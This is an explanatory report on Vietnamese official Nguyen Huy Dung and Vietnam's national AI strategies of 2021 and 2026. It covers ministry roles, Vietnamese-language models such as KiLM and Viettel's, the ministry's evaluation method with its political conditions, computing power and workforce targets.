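# Nguyen Huy Dung and Vietnam's National AI Strategy

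## Nguyen Huy Dung's career and the 2021 AI strategy

Nguyen Huy Dung is a Vietnamese technology official who became a deputy minister of culture, sports and tourism on 21 May 2026. From 2020 to 2024 he was a deputy minister of information and communications. On 26 January 2021, Vietnam adopted its first national AI strategy, the National Strategy on Research, Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence to 2030. The government approved its replacement on 28 August 2026. The Ministry of Information and Communications had a large share of the work under the 2021 strategy, but the Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) drafted and led it.

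Vietnamese people are usually called by their given name, which comes last, and several senior officials are named Dung. Nguyen Huy Dung is a different person from Nguyen Chi Dung and Ho Quoc Dung, who have both served as deputy prime minister. Nguyen Huy Dung's superior at the Ministry of Information and Communications (the information ministry) was Minister Nguyen Manh Hung, who has spoken about AI much more often.

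### Posts and dates

Dung, a native of Hanoi born in 1983, studied information technology in Singapore on a full scholarship. Trong Dat reported for the news site VietnamNet that by 2020 Dung had spent 13 years at the information ministry, rising from specialist to head of its information security authority and then of its Authority of Information Technology Application. Thuy Dung writes in *New Deputy Minister of Information and Communications appointed*, the government's notice of his next promotion, that the latter authority advised on and regulated the use of IT in state agencies, companies and the wider community. Neither account dates the two directorships. Trong Dat also credits Dung with helping Vietnam climb 50 places in global rankings of information safety between 2017 and 2019, but his report covers an appointment ceremony, where praise is expected, and doesn't show how much Dung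 contributed to the climb.

Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc made Dung a deputy minister in 2020. Tran Thuong of VietnamNet lists Dung's responsibilities as cybersecurity, digital transformation (the move of government, business and daily life onto digital systems), digital infrastructure, digital government, the digital economy and digital society, but does not mention AI by name.

Official and press accounts disagree about which ministry Dung served in as deputy minister. Khanh Phuong's *New Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism appointed* (2026), a notice on the government's news portal, calls him a former deputy minister of science and technology. Tran Thuong says he held the post at the former information ministry, and the appointment records support this. The 2020 notice names the information ministry. A later notice, Thuy Dung's *New Deputy Minister of Information and Communications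 appointed* (2023), lists Nguyen Huy Dung among that ministry's five deputy ministers in November 2023, and Bao Thai Nguyen's *Prime Minister approves election results of Chairman of Thai Nguyen* (2024) gives his years there as 2020 to 2024. The two ministries merged in 2025, after Dung had left. The science ministry took over many of the information ministry's responsibilities, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Vietnam Country Commercial Guide*. Khanh Phuong probably used the successor ministry's name.

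Dung next moved to Thai Nguyen, a province north of Hanoi, where the Communist Party named him deputy secretary of its provincial committee on 27 August 2024. The provincial council then elected him chair of the People's Committee, the provincial government, with 98.43% of the vote, and the prime minister approved the result on 14 September. He was still chair on 3 March 2025, when Hang Nga (2025), in *Appointing Head of Thai Nguyen Industrial Parks' Management Board*, reported him handing over an appointment decision. The date of his departure is less clear. Bao Khanh reported for VietnamNet that the council elected Vuong Quoc Tuan to succeed Pham Hoang Son on 17 November 2025, so at least one other person held the post between Dung and Tuan.

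Dung moved from Thai Nguyen to full-time membership of the Party's Central Steering Committee for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, though the notices of May 2026 do not give the date. The committee covers the same field as Resolution 57, which the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, issued on 22 December 2024. According to VnExpress's summary, the resolution makes science, technology, innovation and digital transformation the country's most important breakthrough and the main force for developing production. The committee was meeting by 20 January 2025. Dung's membership ended soon after the move to the culture ministry. The Politburo reconstituted the committee on 30 July 2026 with 31 members, all listed in the Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation* (2026). The list includes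 the culture minister, Lam Thi Phuong Thanh, but not Dung.

By then he had a seat on a different committee with a very similar name, which belongs to the Government rather than the Party and also covers administrative reform and Project 06, a programme on population data and electronic identity. Prime Minister Le Minh Hung appointed Dung to it on 9 June 2026, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Thứ trưởng Bộ VHTT&DL Nguyễn Huy Dũng làm Ủy viên BCĐ* (2026). The committee advises the prime minister, comments on national strategies in its field and presses ministries and provinces to carry them out, but the Government and the prime minister make the decisions. Báo Văn Hóa's *Thứ trưởng Nguyễn Huy Dũng làm Tổ phó Tổ Giúp việc BCĐ* (2026) reports that he became deputy head of the committee's support team a day later.

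On 27 November 2026 Dung, still deputy culture minister, told staff of the Vietnam Fine Arts Museum that technology was a means of fulfilling the museum's mission, as Báo Văn Hóa's *Thứ trưởng Nguyễn Huy Dũng* (2026) reported. The museum had by then digitised more than 20,000 objects.

### How the 2021 strategy came about, and its legal form

On 26 December 2019, the prime minister assigned the science ministry (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ) to draft an AI strategy in coordination with other ministries. In its background study, *Báo cáo phân tích xây dựng chiến lược trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2021), the ministry counted 35 countries that had drawn up AI plans or strategies by March 2019 and conceded that AI research and use in Vietnam were still limited and short of what the economy needed. It divided AI into systems for particular jobs, such as translation or face recognition, and general systems able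 to match people across a wide range of problems. The ministry judged the second kind out of reach for the near future. That was an ordinary view in 2020, and it helps to explain why the strategy is mostly about applying AI sector by sector.

Deputy Prime Minister Vu Duc Dam signed the strategy on the prime minister's behalf as Decision 127/QD-TTg. It is legally an order to the administration, not a statute of the National Assembly. The science ministry proposed it, and it took effect on signature. The last article of *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application through 2030* (2021), the Ministry of Science and Technology's English translation of the Decision, directs ministers, heads of agencies and the chairs of provincial People's Committees to implement it. Dung was one of those chairs from September 2024. The Decision contains no budget and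 no penalty for missing a target. The money was to come from the state, companies, foreign donors and other lawful sources, and each ministry and province had to estimate its own costs.

### The targets

The Decision's general aim was to make Vietnam a centre for developing AI solutions and applications in ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) and the world by 2030. It set two rounds of targets under this aim.

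| Target | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in ASEAN for AI research, development and application | Top 5 | Top 4 |
| Rank in the world | Top 60 | Top 50 |
| National centres for big-data storage and high-performance computing | 1 | 3, joined in a network with other centres |
| Open datasets for AI work | No number | 50 |
| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 |
| Research and training institutions | 10 key institutions, new or upgraded | At least 1 in ASEAN's top 20 |
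| AI brands with a regional reputation | 5 | 10 |
| AI startups and investment in AI | Increase, no number | No number |

An outsider could count the computing centres and datasets. The ranking targets are harder to verify because the Decision does not specify an index, and a country's rank depends a good deal on what an index measures. The targets are also modest, since ASEAN had ten members in 2021 and the first target was a place in the upper half, followed by a rise of one place over the next five years. The Decision also gives no criteria for judging whether a brand is "regionally prestigious".

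Resolution 57 later set higher targets. According to the U.S. Commerce Department, it calls for Vietnam, by 2030, to be among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development and to have attracted direct investment from at least three of the world's leading technology corporations.

The science ministry was responsible for checking progress. Ministries and provinces had to report to it by 15 December each year, and it then reported to the prime minister. It was also to organise a preliminary review of the period up to 2025. *National Strategy on R&D and Application of AI*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still listed the strategy as not evaluated in July 2024.

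### Which ministry did what

The Decision assigns tasks to the science ministry and 16 other ministries and agencies. The science ministry's research tasks are basic work on AI, "reverse engineering" of existing technology at selected institutes, key laboratories, and platforms for natural language processing (the use of computers to handle human language), computer vision and robotics. The ministry is also responsible for intellectual property rules and for building open datasets.

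The information ministry's list is about as long, and much of it concerns data. It had to draft rules on electronic transactions, data sharing and sandboxes, which are separate legal regimes for trying out AI in practice. It had to set technical standards for AI products, decide which government databases other bodies and the public could use, and bring those databases into the National Data Portal. It was also to attract private partners to help build computing power, meaning the processors and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Its other tasks covered short training courses, public awareness and incentives for Vietnamese technology companies.

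The Ministry of National Defence, the Ministry of Public Security and the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology were each to build one of the three national computing centres, with the information and science ministries in a coordinating role. The Ministry of Public Security was also responsible for the rules on privacy, and the Ministry of Justice for those on legal liability. The Ministry of Education and Training led the main project on skilled people. The Ministry of Planning and Investment was to attract venture capital and foreign technology firms, and the Ministry of Finance was to find the money. Most of the remaining bodies had to promote AI in their own sectors. For the culture ministry, where Dung now works, this meant developing a digital cultural industry and automating the building of databases on heritage and tourist destinations.

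This division made different bodies responsible for computing power, data and language research. The split mattered more once large language models arrived, because building one takes all three. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The Decision mentions natural language processing and refers a few times to virtual assistants, programs that answer questions or do tasks in conversation, as a way to help online shoppers and bank customers, but it does not mention large language models. The information ministry later added Vietnamese-language models to its plans. These are large language models built or adapted to work well in Vietnamese, whether or not anyone trained them from scratch in Vietnam.

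### What Dung's office could decide

Dung's portfolio overlapped heavily with the information ministry's tasks. Data sharing between agencies fits under digital government, computing platforms under digital infrastructure, and help for AI companies under the digital economy. A deputy minister with that portfolio could supervise the drafting of rules and standards, push agencies to open their databases and organise support for companies. But the Decision is addressed to ministers, so formal responsibility for these tasks lay with Hung, and Dung was one of several deputies.

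The office could not change the targets, which the prime minister had set, or direct the science ministry's research programme. It had no control over the three computing centres or other ministries' funds.

Dung did have one position that let him deal directly with other ministries, a seat on the National Committee on Digital Transformation. The government set up the committee in September 2021 out of an older committee on electronic government, and the prime minister chaired it. The Ministry of Information and Communications' *Deputy PM Tran Hong Ha joins VN Committee on Digital Transformation* lists 13 ordinary members, of whom twelve are ministers or officials of similar rank and Dung is the only deputy minister. That suggests real standing in digital policy, but reporting on the AI strategy went through the science ministry, not this committee.

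### The digital programme and the authorship of the AI strategy

Dung demonstrably helped to make the National Digital Transformation Program, which the prime minister approved in June 2020, seven months before the AI strategy. It set goals for 2025, with a vision to 2030, in areas such as electronic payment accounts, fibre-optic broadband for households and communes, and digital platforms for businesses in industrial parks. Trong Dat credits Dung with advising on the program, editing it and organising its implementation, but does not mention the AI strategy.

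The evidence suggests that Dung did not help draft the 2021 AI strategy, although he was a deputy minister when it came out and it was close in date and subject to the earlier document. The Ministry of Science and Technology (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ) names eight members of the strategy's drafting board and 17 members of its editorial team, two of whom sat on both, and Dung is in neither group. Other ministries took part in the consultation, so he may have commented on a draft, but these records don't show that he did. They also don't quote him on the strategy between 2021 and 2024, though he may still have spoken about it.

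The programme and the strategy overlap in one project. An appendix to the Decision lists five key projects for the decade. The information ministry leads only the fourth, which is to support AI companies "in accordance with the National digitalization program".

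## Vietnamese-language models, data and computing power

Companies in Vietnam have made Vietnamese-language models in two ways. Zalo, which runs a messaging app, trained its KiLM model from scratch and chose all the training text. Viettel, the military's telecoms group, took Nemotron 3 Super, a model that the American chip company NVIDIA had released for others to use, and trained it further on Vietnamese material. Both count as Vietnamese-language models because the technical requirements that the information ministry published in 2024 concern what a model can do rather than how its training began.

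### KiLM and Viettel's model

Zalo practised on consumer-grade graphics processors while it waited for eight NVIDIA DGX H100 servers, which arrived in small batches, according to *KiLM*, the company's account of its large language model of the same name. In VietNamNet's *The story behind Zalo's large language model*, Nguyen Ba Dat, product director of Zalo AI, said that Vietnamese had tens of times less digitised text than English or Chinese and that few people in Vietnam had experience of training such models. Zalo nevertheless finished a version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in six months instead of the planned 18, and released a 13-billion-parameter version in 2024. On a visit in May 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung noted that Vietnamese engineers had trained KiLM from scratch on domestic computing infrastructure, as Hạ Chi reported in *Deputy PM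 urges Vietnamese enterprises to pioneer AI and strategic UAV mastery* (2026).

Zalo's evidence for KiLM's quality comes from VMLU, a set of 10,880 multiple-choice questions in 58 subjects. Doanh Nhân Plus reported that the larger version scored 66.07 at the end of 2024, just behind the 66.44 of Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has more than five times as many parameters. That is a strong result for a small model, but Zalo created VMLU, with the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. The answers aren't public, so outsiders can't train on them, but Zalo presumably has them. Nothing suggests that Zalo misused them, though a good result on an independent test would be more convincing. The score is also two years old, and Zalo's account describes no later version.

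Viettel announced its model, VT-Super-120B-A12B, on 29 May 2026. Vietnamese isn't among the seven languages that NVIDIA (2026) lists as supported by the base model, so Viettel had to train it much further. Viettel AI's *Viettel Trains 120-Billion-Parameter Vietnamese Sovereign AI Model* (2026) describes three stages of training. The engineers first continued the model's general training on a large body of Vietnamese text, drawn from administrative records, business data and real conversations. They then trained it on examples of good answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. The company claims that the model is more accurate than others of similar size and has lost none of the base model's ability in English, but the announcement contains no scores. In July Viettel AI (2026) reported strong early results, including on Vietnamese tests, for a 120-billion-parameter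 model on the same base, which it called VAI-LLM. Neither company cites an independent comparison of KiLM with Viettel's model, so their claims don't show which handles Vietnamese better.

Zalo has more control than Viettel over what went into its model. Viettel chose only the data it added to NVIDIA's base model, although it can inspect datasets that NVIDIA used to train the base model and later published. Users' privacy depends on who runs the servers. Viettel AI's *Viettel Pioneers Sovereign AI With NVIDIA* (2026) argues that keeping the company's 22 DGX B200 systems in domestic data centres protects national data. If Viettel also runs the model there, users' questions need not leave the country, even though the base model came from abroad.

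Both companies depend on a foreign supplier, NVIDIA, for the processors they use to train their models. Viettel also relies on NVIDIA for engineering help and for its base model, Nemotron, and plans to adopt newer versions as they come out. If NVIDIA stopped releasing them, Viettel could keep using its current copy but would need another base for its next model.

### The plan of July 2023

The information ministry had set out to promote such models almost three years before Viettel's announcement. Báo Trà Vinh's *Trợ lý ảo giúp giảm gánh nặng, giảm rủi ro pháp lý* (2023) summarises the plan the ministry issued in late July 2023. The ministry argued that a Vietnamese model would use knowledge and training data screened in Vietnam, and that people and companies could build new applications on it at low cost. On 30 June, Minister Nguyen Manh Hung had argued that a virtual assistant would lighten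 civil servants' work and reduce their legal risk, because they may do only what the law allows and face a "forest" of regulations. He also expected other companies to build on the same model, for example to give the public legal help.

The ministry said the two obstacles for developers were gathering raw Vietnamese text to build a full training set and a set of instructions, and getting enough computing power to train a large model. Zalo's engineers ran into both problems the same year. The ministry put its National Digital Transformation Agency in charge of the work, which covered rules, data, the model and assistants for civil servants.

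The ministry had already chosen Viettel in mid-July to carry out research and trials during 2023. Trong Dat reported that the request came from the head of the National Committee on Digital Transformation. Nguyen Huy Dung sat on that committee, but this doesn't show that he had any part in the choice. The ministry wanted an assistant that could handle spoken Vietnamese, run on phones and websites, and draw on the state's portals for administrative documents, procurement and citizens' data. It also wanted the assistant to use domestic search engines to get information from the internet, "with censorship".

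Viettel's first version could answer questions about 20,000 legal documents in force, according to VietNamNet. Hung praised the effort but said development was still at an early stage, and promised to find more people to try the assistant.

### The targets for 2025 and the ranking

The plan's targets for 2025 were a virtual assistant in every state agency and at least one Vietnamese-language model platform able to serve other AI applications.

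Vietnam probably met the target for a model platform. VietNamNet reported that by March 2025 the National Digital Transformation Agency was preparing to test models from Viettel, VNPT, FPT, MISA, VNG and other companies, and had largely finished trial connections to them. This implies outside software could already use at least some of them.

Whether the target for assistants was met is more doubtful. VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese tech firms accelerate in 2025, shaping ICT pillars* reports that MISA's AI agents reached tens of thousands of state agencies in 2025. Viettel AI's *Virtual assistant for civil servants* describes Viettel's work with the National Digital Transformation Agency on a tool that helps officials find out which level of government is responsible for a task. Yet Viettel AI's *Piloting the use of the Virtual Assistant supporting officials and civil servants* (2025) shows that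 Hung Yen province was still piloting its assistant two months before the deadline, and on 30 December FPT (2025) promised large-scale deployment in the public sector for the following year. None of these companies gives a count that would establish full coverage. The answer also depends on what it means for an agency to "have" an assistant, because one national tool open to every official would satisfy a loose reading of the target.

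The 2025 ranking was meant to help developers improve their models and give users reason to trust them. A panel from Vietnamese training and research institutions was to assess the models in March, and the science ministry, by then in charge, was to announce the results in April. It isn't clear whether the ministry did, so the ranking is no evidence of which company's model was best or whether any of them beat a foreign one.

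### What Dung and Hung said

The main ministry documents and press reports on models, assistants, data centres, cloud services and data sharing don't quote Dung. He may have spoken about these subjects elsewhere, particularly data sharing and cloud services, which were close to his portfolio. The deputy ministers who appear in these sources are others, such as Phan Tam, who told Korean organisations and businesses about the effort to develop an assistant for each agency, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam developing virtual assistants for every government agency*.

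Hung told the National Assembly in June 2023 that the ministry wanted a "soft management approach" to data centres and cloud computing, which would help the sector grow while protecting national security (Van Minh, *'Soft management approach' for data center services, cloud computing*, 2023). He called the cloud key national infrastructure. He also argued that if Vietnam had its own digital platforms, the wealth from the data on them would stay with the Vietnamese. If 100,000 hotels used software from the Vietnamese company ezCloud, he said, Vietnam would hold the data about its tourism.

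Hung tested narrow virtual assistants himself at a ministry briefing in 2024 and advised department heads to use them daily, as VietNamNet's *MIC targets digital transformation with virtual assistants* describes. That November, he spoke of each civil servant eventually having an assistant, VnEconomy (2024) reported. By 2025, as science minister, he wanted every citizen to have one too, with a public rollout by November and a shared national computing infrastructure for AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Guidelines issued for civil servants using AI chatbots in Government work*.

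### How the ministry's evaluation works

In July 2024 the information ministry (Bộ Thông tin và Truyền thông) issued a method for testing models and assistants, *Hướng dẫn yêu cầu cơ bản và phương pháp đánh giá* (2024). Deputy Minister Pham Duc Long signed it on the minister's behalf. The method is advisory, and ministries and provinces are meant to consult it when they build or choose a system.

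The test starts from a bank of questions with stored answers, which the ministry builds with contributions from the public. The bank contains open questions, multiple-choice questions, tasks such as summarising an article, and requests for information. It covers 49 general fields, from primary-school mathematics to law and religion, and testers can add specialist fields.

Software then picks questions at random, spread evenly across the test's question types and fields, and puts them to the system. A tester accesses a bare language model through an assistant or similar interface. The software compares each reply with the stored answer and calculates a score for each field and each question type. The final mark is the average of these scores, preferably out of 100. An expert council gives the verdict, using the mark as a reference.

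Suppose a test has only two fields and two question types, with the same number of questions in each combination. The scores below are invented.

| | Multiple choice | Open questions | Average for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average for the type | 75 | 55 | **65** |

The system averages 65 both across fields and across question types. The ministry gives no formula for deciding whether to approve a system on the basis of its marks. A council choosing an assistant for lawyers might still approve this one because it scored 80 in law, while another might reject it because it does much worse on open questions.

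The range of question types is an advantage over VMLU. Stanford AI Lab's *Crossing Linguistic Horizons* argues that tests made up only of multiple-choice questions don't necessarily capture the difficulty of using a model in practice. However, open questions and tasks are harder to mark by machine. Software can easily check a letter from A to D, but the ministry doesn't explain how it should score a poem or a summary. The council's judgement therefore matters most for these open answers, where automatic marks are least reliable. The ministry also planned a public "arena" in which users would rate the systems and see the rankings.

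### Political content

The ministry set political conditions as well as technical ones. A model's output must not violate Vietnam's historical traditions, culture, ethics, geography, political viewpoint, territorial sovereignty or good customs. Its replies must not contain harmful content or "sensitive political issues". The same limits, except the ban on sensitive issues, apply to the documents an assistant retrieves to support its answers. Users must be able to report replies that break these limits.

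A model may do well on such a test by repeating official positions. Three of the 49 fields are Marxism–Leninism, Ho Chi Minh Thought, and the ideology and documents of the Communist Party, and the ministry's bank determines the correct answers in these fields too. If the invented test above also included Ho Chi Minh Thought, and the system scored 95 there by repeating official wording, its average would rise from 65 to 75 without any improvement in law or mathematics.

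The effect on a full general test would be much smaller. With equal weights, three fields out of 49 can change the average by about six points at most, and conformity wouldn't help a model solve equations. The objection applies more strongly to the conditions on output. A model can meet them by refusing to discuss a sensitive subject, even if that barely helps the user, and may fail them by answering accurately. The ministry doesn't define "sensitive" or state the penalty for a breach, so much is left to the council's judgment. A high mark is therefore better evidence of competence in physics or grammar than of reliability on Vietnamese politics.

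### Computing power and shared data in 2026

Vietnam had much more computing power in 2026 than when the ministry wrote its plan, but companies owned the best-documented machines for training language models. Viettel says its 22 systems can perform up to 1.5 quintillion calculations per second (1.5 exaFLOPs), about six times the capacity Zalo reports for its eight servers. Viettel plans to share its infrastructure with research institutions, other companies and startups.

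The state opened National Data Center No. 1, under the Ministry of Public Security, in August 2025. Tuoi Tre News reported at the launch that Centres No. 2 and No. 3 would follow, which would bring the total to three, the number the 2021 strategy had set for 2030. A data centre doesn't by itself give researchers processors for training, and the state apparently still had no system for allocating them. Tuoi Tre News' *Building AI capabilities tailored to Vietnam's needs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's regional head, Vikram Rao, proposed in August 2026 that Vietnam draw up a national plan for AI computing. The draft of the 2026 strategy included a platform for coordinating computing capacity.

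Shared data lagged further behind. UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) reports that experts at a March 2025 seminar described the public sector's datasets as vast but fragmented, with limited sharing between agencies. The new data centre was supposed to help. At its opening, Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh told the Ministry of Public Security to build a platform for integrating data. A year later, Lieutenant Colonel Dao Dinh Nam of the National Data Center said the centre had identified priority groups of data for AI, including data for Vietnamese-language models and for testing them. Choosing priorities is an early step, and developers still need data that they can legally obtain and use. The data problem that the ministry described in 2023 has been only partly solved.

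### A national model, an adapted one or a narrow one

The usual argument for a national model is control of data. Nguyen Chi Thanh, deputy chief executive of Viettel Solutions, warned that without a national assistant platform, Vietnamese data would fall into foreign hands and foreign companies would learn how Vietnamese people think and what they like, VietNamNet reported. *Xây dựng hệ sinh thái trí tuệ nhân tạo chủ quyền* (Nguyễn and Nguyễn, 2026) also links a country's mastery of AI on its own territory to the protection of national data. Thanh's company develops assistants, and one of the paper's two writers works for the state telecoms group VNPT, so both arguments come from firms with something to gain. They are good arguments for running AI services in Vietnam, but Viettel's own servers show that this doesn't require a model trained from scratch.

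Training from scratch also gives engineers experience of the whole process and protects the country somewhat if foreign companies stop releasing strong models. However, it makes good results harder to get with limited data. In an early comparison on VMLU's validation questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of *VinaLLaMA* (2023), which was adapted from Meta's LLaMA-2, scored 34.1% when given five examples first. PhoGPT-7B5, a model of similar size trained from scratch in Vietnamese, scored 23.3%, no better than guessing if each question has four options. VinaLLaMA's own developers ran the test, and a Vietnamese team later did far better from scratch with KiLM. Still, most local developers chose adaptation. At the end of 2024, Vietnamese teams held nine of the top ten places among adapted models on VMLU, but only two of the top ten among models trained from scratch.

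NVIDIA also recommends adapting open models, and in August 2026 it proposed helping Vietnam use NVIDIA's tools to develop locally controlled models this way. The advice suits NVIDIA's business, because Vietnam would need processors whether it adapted models or trained them from scratch, and by adapting them with NVIDIA's tools it would also come to rely on NVIDIA's software.

Narrow systems cost even less. Experts at the UNDP seminar described them as cheap, easy to control and quick to produce results from existing data, whereas large models need heavy spending on computing. Tran Manh Quan of Viettel Cyberspace once made a similar argument in VietNamNet's *Four Vietnamese language virtual assistants developed by tech firms*, saying that Viettel's assistants should serve particular fields rather than answer every kind of question, partly to cut costs. The Supreme People's Court has been testing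 an assistant since 2022, before the boom in large language models. *A Small Language Model and Domain-Specific Resources for Vietnamese Public Services* (2026) presents a compact model adapted to questions about public services.

In practice, a developer can combine the two cheaper approaches. Viettel trained a legal model, VAI-LEGAL-1.3, on the Nemotron base with Vietnamese laws and administrative procedures, and more than 1,000 people were testing it by September 2026, according to Viettel AI's *Viettel Advances Legal AI Product With a Specialized Model* (2026). It reports only internal test results, so it is too early to call the product a success. But for most government work, this approach looks like the better use of scarce money and processors, as long as the service runs in Vietnam and somebody other than the developer tests it. The draft of the 2026 strategy proposed eight Vietnamese-language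 models. Eight adaptations would cost far less than eight models trained from scratch, which would compete for the same limited supply of Vietnamese text, engineers and chips.

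## Skilled people, regional standing and the 2026 strategy

### The Thai Nguyen talks

Nguyen Huy Dung's clearest known remarks on computing and skilled people date from 7 March 2025, when he met the leaders of the technology company FPT as chairman of Thai Nguyen's provincial government. Hang Nga (2025) reports in *Chairman Nguyen Huy Dung works with FPT Leader on digital transformation* that Dung called Resolution 57 the province's "guiding principle" and pointed to the students of Thai Nguyen University. The province hoped FPT would draw on these students and look into building a data centre and a high-performance computing centre there. Dung also asked FPT for help with e-commerce, digital film and tea exports.

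Hang Nga's report doesn't mention AI, but FPT (2025) writes in its own account of the meeting that the province's leaders wanted the company to develop AI tools to improve young workers' skills and to study whether a local data centre was feasible. FPT attributes these requests to the leaders as a group, not to Dung personally.

FPT's chief executive, Nguyen Van Khoa, replied mainly on education. He proposed teaching from school through to vocational training, with science, technology and robotics from middle school onwards, and FPT promised to focus on AI training. Khoa expected Thai Nguyen to have a highly skilled workforce in five to ten years, which would put much of the benefit after 2030. FPT's account contains no promise about the data centre. Neither account mentions a contract, a budget or a start date, and it isn't clear whether FPT did any of the work. Dung had left the province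 by November.

Hang Nga reports that the university has 81,000 students in all, while FPT reports 81,000 new students every year. FPT's figure is almost certainly a mistake, because with four-year courses and few dropouts it would mean more than 300,000 students at one provincial university. A total of 81,000 implies an intake of roughly 20,000 a year, still a lot of future graduates for one province. Most of the students probably study something other than technology. Ngo (2025), in *Vietnam set to become a regional AI powerhouse*, puts the national share of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at 28–30%, which at Thai Nguyen would be about 23,000 or 24,000 people.

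Dung's more recent activity on AI has been about culture. In November 2026, when he was also an alternate member of the Party's Central Committee, he twice met Tran Nham (the Vietnamese form of a Chinese name), who directs the AI centre of the China Academy of Art. Báo Văn Hóa's *Kết nối đối tác Trung Quốc* (2026) links the meeting of 24 November to the newspaper's plan for a combined newsroom. The next day's talks were about digital art, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Hợp tác để kiến tạo hệ sinh thái nghệ thuật số* (2026). Dung is not known to have commented publicly on the risks of AI or Vietnam's standing in the field, or on AI at all while he was on the Central Steering Committee.

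### Researchers, engineers and ordinary users

The requests and offers in Thai Nguyen concerned different kinds of skill. AI tools for young workers would make them better users of AI. Robotics lessons might eventually produce engineers, who build and run systems. Neither would add many researchers, who develop new methods and usually need a doctorate. Basic skills can be taught in days or weeks, but an engineer needs years of study and practice. When a company wants to train a language model, a large number of users can't make up for a shortage of engineers.

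Vietnam is short of both engineers and researchers. Ngo counts about 300 people with AI doctorates or in postdoctoral posts, 5,000 AI engineers and roughly 7,000 AI specialists. She doesn't explain how a specialist differs from an engineer, so the groups may overlap.

Ministers have stressed different groups. Nguyen Manh Hung, then science minister, spoke mostly about ordinary users at a conference in September 2025. According to VGP's *Viet Nam to enact AI law in 2025* (2025), he compared AI literacy for all to the country's earlier drive to learn English, and predicted that "social intelligence" would at least double if everyone had a digital assistant. It is unclear how such an increase could be measured.

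Vu Hai Quan, who was science minister by August 2026, has paid more attention to experts. *Việt Nam taps global expertise to develop world-class AI workforce* (Viet Nam News, 2026) describes the voluntary worldwide network of Vietnamese AI experts that his ministry set up. Quan wants its leading members to teach as well as do research. The ministry also plans to copy Singapore's "100 Experiments", in which companies bring practical problems to universities and research institutes, and the state helps with money and rules. This could give engineers and researchers practical training, though it depends on busy people abroad giving their time.

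The ministry's numerical targets have become more precise. Its draft amendment to the 2021 strategy, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia* (2025), had a single target of 1,000 top experts and more than 50,000 "experts and engineers", which merged research with engineering. It also promised basic AI skills for the entire workforce. A later draft, which a ministry official presented in August 2026, had separate figures for four groups, as VietNamNet (2026) reports:

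- 10,000 highly specialised professionals
- at least 50,000 workers with a university qualification in AI
- 500,000 retrained workers
- at least 10 million workers with basic AI skills

A "highly specialised" professional could still mean either a researcher or a senior engineer. The figure of 50,000 is also ambitious if Ngo's count of 5,000 engineers is roughly right. A first degree usually takes about four years, so anyone who starts after 2026 will probably graduate too late to count by 2030. Much of the increase would have to come from current students and from people with other degrees who take a further course. The 2025 draft included conversion courses for engineers and experts from other fields.

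### What a "regional hub" means

Officials and newspapers often call Vietnam a future regional hub or centre for AI, but they don't always mean the same thing.

One meaning is rank in research, as in Resolution 57's top-three target. The government repeated that target in April 2026 in Decision 604, a revision of its general science strategy, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam aims to rank among world's top 50 countries* (2026). Vietnam has a reasonable claim to a high rank by number of papers. Ngo reports that Vietnamese researchers published 134 papers on AI in 2010 and more than 4,000 in 2023, and that the country ranked 26th globally for AI publications in 2022. But UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, warned in October 2025 that quality remained a problem and advised Vietnam to aim for work with more impact.

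A hub can also be a place that sells AI to other countries. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030* (2026) uses the word this way and reports a target of US$5 billion in annual exports.

Hosting data centres is a third possibility. Dung's request to FPT was a small, provincial example, though he doesn't call it an AI hub in either account. The only regional hub in FPT's account is for film and television. Under the 2026 strategy, computing is mainly meant to serve Vietnam's own government, research and companies rather than the region.

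Hung's use of the idea was closer to diplomacy. At a ministerial meeting on AI governance in October 2025, he told delegates from the UN, ASEAN countries and technology companies that Vietnam was ready to be the "AI Competence Center" of the Asia-Pacific. According to Ngo, he offered research, training and technical cooperation, and described governance as a way to build trust. His offer to bring people together and train them would give Vietnam a voice when countries discuss rules, but he didn't claim that Vietnam would write the region's rules.

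A country can succeed in AI by one measure and fall short by another. It can host foreign companies' servers but employ few researchers, or publish thousands of papers but sell little. By Ngo's figures, private investment in Vietnamese AI startups rose from $10 million in 2023 to $80 million in 2024. That is still small compared with an export target of $5 billion.

### From an amendment to a new strategy

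The science ministry at first planned to amend the 2021 strategy, not replace it, and prepared the May 2025 draft for Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh to sign. The overall goal was for Vietnam to rank in the top three in ASEAN and the top 50 in the world for government readiness to use AI, a narrower measure than strength in research or industry. Many of the detailed targets were for 100%: every hospital and school was to use AI, every official was to have a virtual assistant, and AI was to help monitor the health of the whole population. The state's computing centres were to have at least 20,000 graphics processors. Under the draft, provinces had until 30 July 2025 to issue their own AI plans, so if Chinh had signed promptly, Thai Nguyen would have had to write one within weeks.

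On 15 September 2025 Hung promised that Vietnam would promptly update the strategy and issue an AI law by the end of the year. VGP's wording is unclear about whether the deadline covered both. He also said that at least 40% of the National Technology Innovation Fund would support the use of AI, about twice the share in the May draft. The law took effect in March 2026, but the updated strategy did not come until August.

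By then it had become a new document. On 14 August Tran Anh Tu, deputy head of the science ministry's IT industry department, told a conference that the ministry was submitting a "National AI Transformation Strategy" to the prime minister. VietNamNet reported that other ministries had largely agreed to its technical content. Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed it two weeks later as Decision 1671/QD-TTg, according to the State Bank of Vietnam (2026). Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) credits the approval to Prime Minister Le Minh Hung. The two reports are compatible because a deputy can sign on the prime minister's behalf, as Vu Duc Dam did in 2021.

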